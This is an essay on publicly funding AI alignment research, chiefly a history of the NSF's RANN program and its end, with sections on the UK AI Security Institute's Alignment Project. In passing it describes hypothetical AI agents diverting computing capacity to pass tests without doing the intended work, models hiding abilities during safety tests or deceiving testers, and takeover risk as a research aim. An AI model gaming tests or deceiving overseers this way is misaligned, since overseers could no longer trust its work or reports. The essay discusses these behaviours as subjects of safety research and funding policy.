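# What Abandoned Public Research Programs Teach About Funding AI Alignment

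## What mission-directed research and AI alignment mean

Mission-directed research is publicly funded research organized to solve a named problem, such as a disease or an energy shortage. Basic research aims to advance a field of science, and scientists usually propose the topics. Governments have created many mission-directed programs, but they have also cancelled many, merged others into larger offices, or let them drift, so that the work they funded changed while the official mission stayed the same. AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend and stay under human oversight, is now a candidate for mission-directed programs. The older programs are the closest evidence on how a government might fund it.

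### Basic research and missions

In the United States, Congress set the boundary between basic and directed research in law and later changed it. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run most of the country's wartime military research, proposed a national foundation for basic science. According to the ERC Association's *ERC Program Origins*, a history of a later engineering program, senators then fought over who would control the foundation. Harley Kilgore wanted it to emphasize applied research under an administrator appointed by the President. Warren Magnuson, whose views were closer to Bush's, wanted a panel of leading scientists and civilian administrators in charge. President Truman vetoed a bill that followed Bush's approach because the foundation's administrators would not be accountable enough to the President or Congress. A compromise in 1950 created the National Science Foundation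 (NSF).

The *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* directed the new agency to support "basic scientific research" and strengthen "independent research by individuals", and barred it from operating its own laboratories. The only exception for directed work was that the Secretary of Defense could request specific research on matters of national defense. A chemist could therefore win a grant to study how pollutants break down in water, but a city that wanted its river cleaned had no right to the agency's help. A 1953 NSF report, quoted by the Good Science Project, distinguished basic from applied research by "the freedom permitted the scientist". In applied work, the problem is already defined, and the scientist looks for the best solution that meets its conditions.

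Congress widened NSF's charter in *Public Law 90-407* (1968). NSF could now support applied research at universities and other nonprofit institutions at its own discretion. It could also fund applied research at other organizations, such as companies, but only if the President directed it to and the work concerned "national problems involving the public interest". NSF also had to coordinate with any agency already working on the same problem. The provision remains in force in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, which now also mentions engineering research. The 1968 change opened the way for Research Applied to National Needs (RANN), the mission-directed program that NSF ran in the 1970s.

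Applied and mission-directed research overlap, but they are not the same. The US National Institutes of Health is a mission agency because it spends its money through institutes mostly named after diseases. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) describes how the biomedical scientists who manage it have traditionally favored research into how the body works, while members of Congress and patient lobbies have pressed for work aimed directly at cures. The agency's mission explains why it receives money, but does not settle how much of that money should go to basic research.

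Foray and his co-authors also warn against using the two most common examples, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program, as models. In both, the government agency that paid for the technology was also its user, and the program ended when the technology worked. Solving most present-day problems requires many parties to adopt the results, including companies that paid for none of the research. This is true of alignment, since a public agency can fund a better training method, but the companies that build the models decide whether to use it.

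People have since used the term more loosely. The OECD, in *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, complains that the idea has no clear definition and describes "mission-washing", or calling ordinary programs missions to benefit from the term's popularity. A practical test of a mission-directed program is whether someone chooses projects for their relevance to the named problem and can turn down good science that isn't relevant.

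### Alignment and capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that funds alignment work through its Alignment Project. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines AI alignment as work on making AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects, while humans keep the ability to oversee and control it. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety.

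Alignment pretraining is an example of the first. A language model initially learns from an enormous body of text, including a good deal of writing about AI, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is based on the idea that this writing affects how the model later behaves. The paper reports that adding synthetic text to the training mix improved the model's alignment and had only a marginal effect on its general abilities. Inference-time scaling is an example of the second. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The technique brought large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, so developers have reason to want it even without a theory of safety.

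Many projects are harder to sort. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can help an overseer detect deception and also help an engineer build a stronger system. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concludes that the two categories are "not canonically distinguishable". This ambiguity makes capability capture possible, where money meant for alignment ends up paying mainly for more capable AI.

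Researchers also disagree about what alignment is for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates, among other aims, good judgment in ordinary social use from the prevention of an AI takeover, and asks whether progress on one could set back the other. A model that better understands its own situation may make fewer clumsy mistakes but also be better at hiding its abilities during a safety test. The paper presents this as a question for experiments and has no measurements to settle it. Even so, a funding call that specifies only "alignment" leaves applicants to choose which aim to pursue.

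### What companies pay for and what they leave out

AI companies already spend heavily on some alignment work, because customers will not pay for a system that ignores instructions or embarrasses them. The case for public funding depends on what alignment work the companies do not fund.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Suppose the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots, running on that model, give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost, so they pay for extra safety training, and competition drives them to spend more than would maximize the industry's total profits. The supplier's own safety training benefits every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of that gain when it negotiates access fees, so it may invest too little. Tsoy deliberately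 limits the analysis to everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risk, so it is a better guide to what companies will fund than to the size of the most worrying funding gap.

Risks that all firms share are the subject of Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In this model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it, for instance to passing a test without producing the software that the owner wanted. The owner loses income from the diverted capacity and so has a private reason to care. But total diversion across the economy, X, also raises the probability q(X) of a common disaster. If a fraction ρ of income survives the disaster, the expected share that people keep is

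m(X) = 1 − q(X) + ρq(X).

If there is a 10 percent chance of losing half of all income, m is 0.95. Each firm is too small to change X noticeably, so it takes q as given and ignores its own contribution.

Pinter shows that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verifying what the agents do can make people better off. More verification alone does not necessarily do so, because when every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk for now. The model therefore gives a reason for coordination but does not show that the shortfall is currently large.

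Some alignment work is a public good in the economic sense, because one person's use of it takes nothing from another's and the producer cannot easily charge for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this idea to tests of advanced AI systems. Regulators, buyers and rival laboratories all gain from a good test, so whoever pays for it captures only a fraction of its value, and the price of a useful test rises as models improve. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) extends the argument to exploratory safety research, where the costs come early and the ideas are easy to copy. This extension is an inference from the economics of research in general, and nobody has directly measured how much of the value of alignment work its funders capture.

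Bengio and colleagues also point out that companies have less incentive to fund safety when the harms are diffuse and delayed. A method for supervising systems much more capable than today's may earn nothing for years, and by then the company that paid for it may have lost its lead.

Another reason to doubt company funding is that research can produce findings the company doesn't want. A laboratory that shows its own product deceives testers may lose sales or attract a regulator. The evidence is mixed, because companies do sometimes report bad news. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to the models they released after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, nonetheless wants companies to be required to disclose certain severe risks to the government. CNAS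 (2026) singles out models that companies use only internally, which outsiders might otherwise never examine.

None of this proves that grants are the right remedy. CNAS also recommends liability, insurance and government purchasing rules, which would make companies pay for more safety themselves. Grants fit best where such rules can't apply, as with early ideas that no one owns yet. Foray and colleagues write that public money belongs where the expected value to society is high and private willingness to invest is low. A government that followed this principle would skip popular alignment topics that companies already fund well.

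The US government has little room to duplicate private research. According to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, it spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research and development in fiscal 2025, while private AI investment in the country exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, since investment covers much besides research, but the gap is large. National governments also face a version of the companies' problem. If safety is a global public good, as *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Singer, Bello and colleagues, 2025) treats it, each country can wait for another to pay.

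### How the money moves

U.S. federal research money passes through three legal stages. An *authorization* is a law that permits an agency to run a program and often sets a maximum sum, but provides no money. An *appropriation* is the law, normally annual, that supplies the money. An *obligation* is the agency's binding commitment of that money to a recipient, usually through a signed grant or contract. The amounts at each stage can differ widely. *Impacts of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Support on Society* (National Academies, 2024) notes that in 2022 Congress authorized $20 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at NSF. The directorate still needed an appropriation each year.

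The 1968 amendment made NSF's own authorization less secure. The 1950 act had made it permanent, but from fiscal 1970 Congress could appropriate only what it had separately authorized, so the agency needed approval from two sets of committees.

The accounts that the National Science Foundation published for fiscal 1968 show the later stages at work:

| Fiscal 1968 | $ million |
|---|---|
| New appropriation | 495.0 |
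| Unspent balance from earlier years | 36.7 |
| Recovered from the terminated Mohole Project | 21.0 |
| Total available (after rounding) | 552.8 |
| Obligated | 505.2 |
| Held in reserve by the Bureau of the Budget | 46.5 |

Congress had appropriated the money, but the White House budget office of the day withheld $46.5 million of the agency's funds under a separate law. The $21 million was money that NSF had already committed to Mohole, an attempt to drill through the Earth's crust, and that was returned when the project was cancelled. A signed contract protects a project better than an appropriation does, but a project under contract can still be cancelled.

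In Britain, the executive makes the main funding decisions. The Treasury, the finance ministry, sets each department's spending limit for several years at a time in a spending review. Parliament approves the money annually and rarely alters the plans. Ministers then divide their department's limit among its programs, generally without a separate law for each one. A minister can therefore start a multi-year research program quickly and quietly, and a successor can shrink it the same way.

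### Ended is not the same as failed

A list of discontinued NSF programs from around 1970 would mix three different kinds of ending. Mohole ended by *termination*, meaning the work stopped. The agency's first program for research on social problems, begun in 1970, soon ended by *absorption* into RANN. The Sea Grant program, which funded marine research and training, left NSF by *hand-over*, in which a program's results and budget pass to an agency that uses them. NSF made the first Sea Grant awards in fiscal 1968, and in 1970 the government moved the program to the new National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, where it ran for decades.

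A program can also end because it succeeded, as the Manhattan Project did. The OECD counted 241 active missions in 2025, down from 261 the year before, and attributed the drop to the completion of some early missions. But its chart groups "completed or discontinued" missions together, so it doesn't show how many were abandoned. A program's results can also remain useful after it closes. Research under RANN led to wind deflectors for long-haul trucks, which the National Academies credit with fuel savings of 3 to 10 percent.

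A program's survival is equally poor evidence of its merit. Foray and colleagues observe that defense research creates strong political constituencies for continued spending, and that farm groups have at times captured the agenda of agricultural research. Such programs can last because their beneficiaries defend them, even after the research has drifted toward small improvements that the beneficiaries would have paid for themselves.

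### The limits of case evidence

Few programs are well documented, and those that are tend to be the memorable ones. Foray and colleagues found that debates about new missions drew almost entirely on Manhattan and Apollo, which are famous because they worked. The OECD reports a similar bias in current research, where scholars of missions mostly come from science and technology policy and tend to overlook missions that rely on social change. A small program that closed without controversy may have no written history.

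Participants have written much of the rest. The ERC Association's account of RANN relies partly on a 2003 analysis that Richard Green, formerly the program's deputy head, wrote with the journalist Wil Lepkowski. Green knew the internal disputes firsthand and had an interest in how they would be remembered. The association also has a stake, since it presents RANN as a forerunner of the engineering centers it celebrates. Participants are most reliable on dates, budgets and procedures, which other documents can confirm, and least reliable on why a program ended.

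Comparing similar programs corrects part of this. If a program lost its funding after a change of government, it helps to check whether a similar program with a different host agency or a longer budget survived the same change. If the survivor had the same supposedly fatal flaw, that flaw probably did not end the other program. Statistical studies of many grants or projects deserve more weight than any single history because they include the forgotten cases. Such studies are much more common for narrow questions, such as how the method of choosing projects affects results, than for why whole programs end.

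## The National Science Foundation's RANN program, 1971 to 1978

In 1971 NSF began Research Applied to National Needs (RANN), a program to solve practical problems. Over about seven years it spent close to half a billion dollars on subjects ranging from solar heating to city management. RANN is the closest precedent for a government that wants an existing science agency to take on AI alignment.

### A small first attempt

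NSF first responded to its 1968 charter change with a modest program called Interdisciplinary Research Relevant to Problems of Our Society (IRRPOS). Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*, the agency's own short history, gives the program's fiscal 1970 appropriation as $6 million. *In War and Peace* (2002), the memoir of Stever, a later NSF director, gives about $13 million a year, which may be the figure for the program's second and last year.

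Applicants had to explain how their work might affect society. The first grants paid for studies of fire protection, lead pollution and genetic mutations caused by chemical pollution, according to the historian Janet Abbate's *Applied Science as a Political Construct*. Scientists sent in many proposals, especially on the environment, cities and energy. But NSF still waited for researchers to suggest projects, as it did in basic science. Some of the officials it transferred to run IRRPOS were also not fully committed to the program, according to the ERC Association. IRRPOS widened the range of research NSF funded, but nobody had the job of deciding which problems mattered most.

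### The budget office's offer

NSF was short of money when IRRPOS began. The Vietnam War and new social programs had squeezed civilian research, and NSF's budget for fiscal 1970 was smaller than its budget for fiscal 1966. William McElroy, a biochemist who became director in 1969, wanted to raise the agency's budget from a little over $400 million to $1 billion within three years, and he worked closely with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to do so.

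OMB had its own reasons to want a new program. The economy was weak, and the Nixon administration had told agencies to spend more in fiscal 1972 to stimulate it. OMB officials also wanted NSF to help create jobs for the many scientists who had earned doctorates during the boom years. At a meeting in the OMB director's office on December 13, 1970, OMB offered McElroy another $100 million for NSF, an increase of almost 20 percent, if the agency would phase out its grants to universities as institutions, cut back its education programs and substantially expand applied research. Stever calls the offer a "bribe" and says he would have accepted it too.

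Mazuzan adds that OMB intended only about half of the new money for applied research. The rest would help NSF take over basic research that the Defense Department could no longer fund under the Mansfield amendment, a 1970 law that limited the military to research with a clear military purpose. Mazuzan dates the offer to December 1971, but this must be a mistake, since RANN was already running by then.

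Green, RANN's former deputy head, and Lepkowski describe a threat instead in *A Forgotten Model for Purposeful Science* (Issues in Science and Technology). They write that OMB head George Shultz told NSF's governing body, the National Science Board, that the administration would deny any budget increase unless the board supported RANN. The two versions are compatible, because in both NSF could have more money only if it took the program. According to the ERC Association, OMB also refused to accept a repackaged IRRPOS. The board therefore approved a program that NSF would probably not have started by itself, and to get it, gave up programs that universities valued.

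Members of the House science committee objected to the bargain's cuts in university support and complained that NSF was "almost moving into a mission-type agency". Congress reduced the administration's fiscal 1972 request for RANN by $30 million, to $54.1 million out of $622 million for all of NSF, and restored the money for universities and education. The administration then impounded, or refused to spend, the restored money, so universities lost the grants anyway. RANN went ahead at a reduced size.

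The House committee also thought that the users of research should control it as far as possible, so that transportation research, for example, would belong with the Department of Transportation. Its science subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to collect opinions. GAO's *Observations Of Various Organizations And Individuals On Certain Aspects Of Federal Support* summarizes 122 responses from government, universities and industry. Respondents generally thought that agencies with specific missions should sponsor research in their own fields and that NSF should take the problems outside them. NSF's deputy director had told Congress much the same. RANN was therefore limited at the start mainly to problems that no department clearly owned.

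### A NASA team inside a science agency

NSF set up RANN in early 1971 under a new Directorate for Research Applications. Stever dates the start to February 1, while GAO's 1975 audit, *Opportunities For Improved Management Of The Research Applied To National Needs (RANN)*, dates it to March. Much of RANN's research was already under way at NSF, including IRRPOS, earthquake engineering and weather modification.

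Alfred Eggers, who led RANN, came to NSF from NASA, where he had worked on the aerodynamics of spacecraft re-entry. Several of his senior staff, including Green, had worked on the Apollo moon program. NSF's biographies of its directors describe McElroy's decision to bring in NASA administrators as controversial.

Eggers's team ran RANN differently from the rest of NSF. An ordinary NSF program officer received proposals in a field such as chemistry and funded the best of them. RANN's staff started with a problem, divided it into research topics, and invited universities and, from 1972, companies to submit proposals. They planned to carry promising work as far as a proof of concept, then transfer it to a company, a federal agency, or a state or local government. But GAO found that they made only limited use of formal calls for proposals and relied heavily on unsolicited ideas from researchers.

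Unlike Apollo, RANN had to persuade outside users to adopt its results. Abbate concludes that NSF lacked the capacity to manage large applied projects, even with the NASA recruits, and that scientists used to working independently did not coordinate well on such projects.

Green and Lepkowski write that many of NSF's core staff resented RANN's schedules and milestones. A reporter for the journal *Science*, whom Abbate quotes, argued in 1971 that the deeper objection was to NSF setting goals for researchers, whatever type of research they did. McElroy seems to have come to a similar view. On leaving NSF in 1972, he said that using the words "applied research" had perhaps been a mistake, because good science on major social problems was something else.

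### Two areas or thirty-seven

In 1969, before RANN existed, NSF asked the National Academy of Engineering for advice on its applied research. The academy's Committee on Public Engineering Policy produced two reports the following year. In the report on management, an eight-member task force recommended that NSF create a separate unit for applied research and give it 20 to 30 percent of an enlarged budget. The task force also advised NSF to begin with perhaps two program areas, because spreading the money over several would leave none with enough.

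NSF created the separate unit but gave RANN only about 9 percent of its fiscal 1972 budget. It also opened many areas at once. Green and Lepkowski list six broad ones:

| Area | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Advanced technology applications | Earthquake engineering, fire research, responses to natural hazards |
| Energy research and technology | Solar and geothermal energy, energy storage, vehicle engines, fuel transportation |
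| Environmental systems and resources | Regional environments, trace contaminants, weather modification |
| Social systems and human resources | City services, social data, economic productivity |
| Exploratory research and problem assessment | Effects of new technologies, newly identified problems |
| Intergovernmental science | Helping state and local governments use research |

The boundaries changed over time. Energy was at first one topic within advanced technology. GAO counted the intergovernmental work, which cost only about $1 million a year, as a separate activity in the same directorate.

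RANN's work was spread across many more areas than its six headings. In April 1974 GAO asked RANN's program managers what they were responsible for, and they named 37 program and subprogram areas, 11 of them in energy. NSF's official count was slightly lower. An even split of that year's $75.1 million would have given each of the 37 areas about $2 million. If NSF had followed the 1970 advice and split its smaller fiscal 1972 spending between two areas, each would have had about $27 million.

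Much of this spread was unplanned. About 35 percent of the 37 areas had come to RANN from elsewhere in NSF, and another 14 percent came solely from the interests and experience of RANN's own staff.

RANN had written criteria for choosing research areas, and GAO thought they closely resembled those the 1970 task force had suggested. RANN's staff asked whether a problem was important, whether science could make a difference to it, whether the benefits would exceed the costs, and whether enough skilled people were available. But the task force had also proposed asking whether limited funds could support the research successfully, and RANN's list had no clear equivalent. An area could pass RANN's tests even if RANN could not afford to fund every area that passed.

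RANN's advisory committee repeated the warning in December 1971. Its members unanimously supported the program's general direction, but saw a serious risk that RANN would take on too many problems to achieve significant results in any of them. GAO reported in 1975 that the committee had not met since June 1972.

One large benefit of RANN's breadth was that NSF already had a solar energy program when Arab oil producers imposed their embargo in October 1973. The companion report from 1970 drew on about 700 suggestions from engineers and ranked the environment first and social research second. Energy was not among its four ranked priorities. If NSF had chosen only the top two, it would have had no solar program and would have put much more of its money into social research. Reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences called RANN's social science "not impressive" in 1976, although larger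 and steadier funding might have improved it.

### The budget and the loss of solar energy

GAO's audit gives RANN's obligations for its first five fiscal years. The last figure is an estimate.

| Fiscal year | Obligations, $ million | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 34.0 | – |
| 1972 | 53.8 | +58% |
| 1973 | 69.9 | +30% |
| 1974 | 75.1 | +7% |
| 1975 | 82.7 | +10% |

Funding for these years totals $315.5 million. The ERC Association puts RANN's total allocation at $468.3 million, which leaves about $152.8 million for the period after June 1975.

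The steady rise in the table hides a much larger change in fiscal 1975. Congress had appropriated $143.4 million for RANN that year, almost twice what the program had obligated the year before. GAO explains what happened to it:

143.4 − 51.4 − 8.0 − 1.3 = 82.7

The $51.4 million was for solar and geothermal research, which moved to the new Energy Research and Development Administration under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. NSF postponed another $8.0 million until fiscal 1976 to help reduce federal spending and moved about $1.3 million to its other programs.

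Solar energy research had grown quickly. In January 1972 NSF and NASA set up a panel of about 40 scientists, engineers, sociologists and environmentalists to assess solar energy. The panel recommended research on heating and cooling buildings, turning organic material into fuel, and generating electricity, and RANN started programs on all three. After the embargo, a federal study called *The Nation's Energy Future* proposed faster work on solar and geothermal energy, and funding for that work increased. Abbate writes that energy eventually took up half of RANN's budget, and Mazuzan says that about two-thirds of the energy work went to the new agency. These estimates fit GAO's figures reasonably well, since $51.4 million is about 72 percent of half the fiscal 1975 appropriation.

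This was a success by RANN's own standards, because its managers aimed to develop an idea until another organization was ready to take it over, and a new agency did. But the appropriation moved with the research. RANN lost the work that had persuaded Congress to double its funding and kept its smaller, less proven projects.

The remaining $152.8 million covered roughly two and a quarter years, from July 1975 to September 1977, or about $68 million a year. The comparison is only approximate because it sets total allocations against yearly obligations, but it suggests that RANN was already shrinking before NSF decided to close it.

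### Two accounts of the end

Stever, who had supported RANN, left NSF in 1976 to become President Ford's science adviser in a new White House office. Richard Atkinson took over as acting director and became director in May 1977, after Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president.

According to Green and Lepkowski, Atkinson was unfriendly to RANN from the start. He created a task force to review the program. RANN's supporters believed he had rigged the task force, but Green and Lepkowski give no evidence for this. It concluded that RANN was a distraction from NSF's main job, supporting undirected university research, and recommended ending it. NSF had shut the program down by September 1977.

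According to the ERC Association, Atkinson formed a task force in 1976 to consider the future of engineering and applied research. It proposed a new directorate linked to RANN, but Atkinson did not adopt the proposal because engineers showed little enthusiasm for a link to a program that already seemed to be failing. Later that year he appointed a wider "science applications" task force. Library catalogues list its report as Whinnery (1977), in *Science applications*. The ERC Association says the second task force's members supported NSF's role in applied and interdisciplinary research but thought RANN needed "structural coordination" with the rest of the agency.

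Both accounts say that Atkinson wanted to end RANN as a separate program, but they disagree about whether the task force rejected the idea behind it. On this point the ERC Association's version is more convincing, because it quotes the report and fits what NSF did next. Atkinson replaced RANN with a new Directorate for Applied Science and Research Applications (ASRA) and later proposed doubling ASRA's budget. He would have had little reason to do that if he rejected applied research altogether. But Green had helped run a unit that chose its own problems and managed its own projects, so to him, putting RANN under closer control by the rest of NSF would have looked much like closing it.

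The dates also fit together once the decision is separated from its legal effect:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | The science applications task force reports |
| August 1977 | Atkinson proposes a new directorate to replace RANN's |
| September 1977 | Green and Lepkowski's date for the shutdown |
| January 5, 1978 | Atkinson announces ASRA |
| February 6, 1978 | ASRA takes effect and RANN officially ends |

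The last two dates come from the NSF newsletter issue *Reorganization of RANN and Establishment of ASRA*. It also listed awards from October to December 1977, so NSF was still funding this kind of research after September. Abbate adds that the National Science Board recommended ending RANN in 1977, which suggests the decision had support above the director.

Atkinson said publicly that the change would strengthen the links between problem-oriented research and NSF's basic research. In another notice, NSF said that ASRA "both replaces and incorporates many of the functions" of RANN. NSF's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report for Fiscal Year 1978* describes two units in the new directorate that continued parts of RANN, one for problem-focused research and one for work with state and local governments. In his opening statement to that report, Atkinson praises research in applied science but does not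 name RANN.

In the terms of the previous section, RANN mostly ended by absorption, after handing over its solar research. But Green and Lepkowski are right that its original approach did not last. In 1979 NSF merged ASRA into a Directorate for Engineering and Applied Science, where the remains of RANN received little attention. In 1981 NSF dropped "applied science" from the name and distributed applied research among its research directorates. Many of the research topics survived, as did a small office for interdisciplinary work, but NSF no longer had a large unit that chose national problems and built research programs around them.

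### What survived

Green and Lepkowski claim many descendants for RANN, but the evidence for them is uneven. The transfers to other agencies are the easiest to confirm because independent sources record them. The solar program went to the energy agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Abbate confirms that NSF also transferred its research on the Chesapeake Bay to the Environmental Protection Agency and its fire research to the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology. RANN did not start the fire research, which IRRPOS was already funding.

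Earthquake engineering is a similar case. *Research Applied to National Needs*, a chapter of NSF's 1971 annual report, lists it with weather modification among the programs that existed when RANN began. NSF moved both into ASRA in 1978. RANN kept earthquake research going and brought it closer to practical users, but the field did not depend on RANN to exist.

There is a stronger case that RANN invented the small-business grants. Green and Lepkowski credit it with devising Small Business Innovation Research, which pays small companies to carry out risky early research. In 1982 Congress required other large research agencies to set up similar programs, and NSF was still running its own when it reorganized its engineering programs in 1985. The grant program is probably RANN's most widely copied result, and it is a way of giving out money rather than a solution to any of the problems RANN had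 named.

RANN also funded early university-industry centers, including one at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and one on polymer manufacturing at MIT. The ERC Association traces NSF's later Engineering Research Centers partly to them, which is plausible because two RANN officials became the first managers of the later program.

Green and Lepkowski overstate RANN's role when they say that interdisciplinary research at NSF got its start there. IRRPOS came earlier, and the National Academies describe a 1954 Princeton project in which mechanical engineers and architects studied how a building's features affect heat control. RANN made such work larger and more visible. It was also an early funder of technology assessment, the study of a new technology's likely effects. But Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, the year after RANN began, so RANN is unlikely to have been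 a major cause of the office's creation.

There is less evidence about how often RANN's results changed anything. *RANN utilization experience*, a 1975 report to NSF, examined 21 projects whose results people had used, including a method for bending large steel beams precisely and ways to make city services more productive. NSF's managers chose them as good examples, so the report can show that RANN sometimes succeeded but not how often. GAO's audit the same year found that RANN needed to involve users earlier and improve its system for reviewing proposals.

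### Why it ended

RANN had few defenders inside NSF. Most accounts mention that the agency's scientists feared it would take money from basic research. At first this fear had little basis, because the $100 million offer, which required NSF to take on applied research, was also meant to support basic research that the military had dropped. NSF records that its budget grew by almost 50 percent under McElroy, though much of the growth went to large-scale applied research. But the same bargain cost universities their institutional grants, so the people who lost money could blame RANN. McElroy and Stever argued that much of RANN's money paid for basic research, but this did not satisfy the program's strongest critics.

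NSF nonetheless tolerated applied research. It had supported earthquake engineering before RANN and continued to do so afterward. RANN differed in having a separate staff and the authority to choose problems, which suggests that the conflict was mainly about who controlled the research. A program that let scientists propose the problems would probably have met less resistance, but IRRPOS had worked that way and OMB had refused to settle for it.

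Because RANN was imposed on NSF, it depended on the White House. The White House science office chaired the committee that coordinated RANN with other agencies until Nixon abolished the office in 1973. RANN's own head then became the chairman. GAO found that between March 1973 and September 1974 the committee held a single informal meeting and kept no minutes. Stever, who was both NSF director and science adviser during those years, still supported RANN, but other agencies had less reason to see it as a White House priority.

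RANN's breadth probably hurt its reputation more than its finances. Congress kept increasing the program's funding until 1975 despite the scattered portfolio. But with so many small areas, NSF struggled to show that RANN had solved any particular problem, and Abbate lists thinly spread spending and excessive promises among the reasons people came to see it as a failure. Solar energy was the main exception, but it was handed over, and after 1975 NSF could no longer point to it as RANN's own work. That loss would have mattered less if RANN had built up another success of similar size.

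Green and Lepkowski place more weight on party politics, writing that the Carter administration killed a Republican program and a Democratic Congress did nothing to save it. The timing does not support party politics as the main cause. Democrats had also controlled Congress when it cut RANN's first full request in 1971 and when it nearly doubled the program's money for fiscal 1975. The law that made RANN possible was the work of two Democrats, Representative Emilio Daddario and Senator Edward Kennedy. Mazuzan says that NSF began to phase the program out in 1975 and 1976, while Ford was president. By the time Carter took office in January 1977, RANN had lost its most successful research and the NSF director who supported the program, and Atkinson had appointed the task force whose report led to its replacement.

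## Public programs that fund alignment research now

Britain and the United States have each set up two main programs that pay outside researchers for alignment work or work close to it. All four look small beside RANN. The largest published budget is £59 million for Britain's Safeguarded AI, or about $78 million at $1.33 to the pound. RANN obligated almost that much in fiscal 1974 alone, when a dollar bought far more.

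### The UK's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's technology department, launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, according to the UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*. The fund began with just over £15 million from backers including Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organization CIFAR, two British public funders, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute joined later, and the total had reached £27 million by the first awards in February 2026. The AI Security Institute attributes £5.6 million of this to OpenAI but does not break down the rest, so it is unclear how much of the fund is public money.

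The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* bases the institute's topics on two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Both fit the definition of alignment used here. Work on the first can assume that a model is untrustworthy and look for ways to contain it, while work on the second has to change what the model aims at.

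The funded projects come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. According to UK AISI, one project at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers also train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives shape the behavior of AI systems, including what happens when a designer deliberately makes a system forget things.

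Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to the AI Security Institute's website for the program, *The Alignment Project*, recipients could also get cloud computing, advice from the institute's alignment researchers, and, if their work had commercial uses, private investment.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and whether its results could be used. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 to fund. The awards came less than seven months after launch. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

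The 800 applications show that many researchers wanted the money, but not how many of their projects were good. The 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded are a better guide to what a larger budget could have bought. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 funded projects, the average award was about £450,000, and funding the other 41 at that size would have cost about £18 million more. This is an upper estimate, because the reviewers presumably rejected some of them on quality.

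### The round that did not open

When the AI Security Institute announced the awards in February 2026, it promised to open the next round that summer, and the government's press release gave the same timing. The institute has since changed its notice to applicants. It now tells them that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run further academic grant programs. The notice gives no reason.

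In the same year, the institute lost its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and several members of its alignment team to a new nonprofit called Resolution. Neither organization has linked the departures to the missing second round. Losing senior members would still have made a second round harder to manage, because the alignment team had run the Alignment Project and worked with shortlisted applicants on their proposals.

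Other facts are evidence against a general retreat. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising for someone to lead alignment work on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a government spending plan of October 24 also expands the institute's funding. But that money came too late for a summer round, so it does little to explain why the round did not open.

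The institute has also tended to start new grant schemes under new names. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two earlier ones. Its first scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on how AI might disrupt systems such as financial markets and energy grids. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million and offered up to £200,000 per project for research on security and misuse. The "further academic grant programs" could therefore include alignment under another title. University groups would find a regular call more useful, because they can't plan around a possible future scheme as they can around a yearly deadline.

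### Where the staff went

Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the government. At Resolution, which launched as Sequent, he and his colleagues from the institute joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

The founders' main reason was the risk that AI will become far more capable than people before anyone knows how to align it, which they think could happen within a few years. They doubt that the mostly experimental methods used by AI companies will show in advance that such a system is safe. They want mathematical or scientific grounds for expecting a model that behaves well in training to also behave well in long tasks outside it. They don't think any single approach is likely to provide this, so they plan to pursue many at once, hoping that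 one succeeds.

They also gave practical reasons for building one large organization. Using AI systems to do much of the research requires a lot of computing power. Companies may refuse to share their best models with groups that have weak security, and a large group can spread the cost of security over many projects. Ideas should also move faster within one organization than between separate ones that compare notes every six months.

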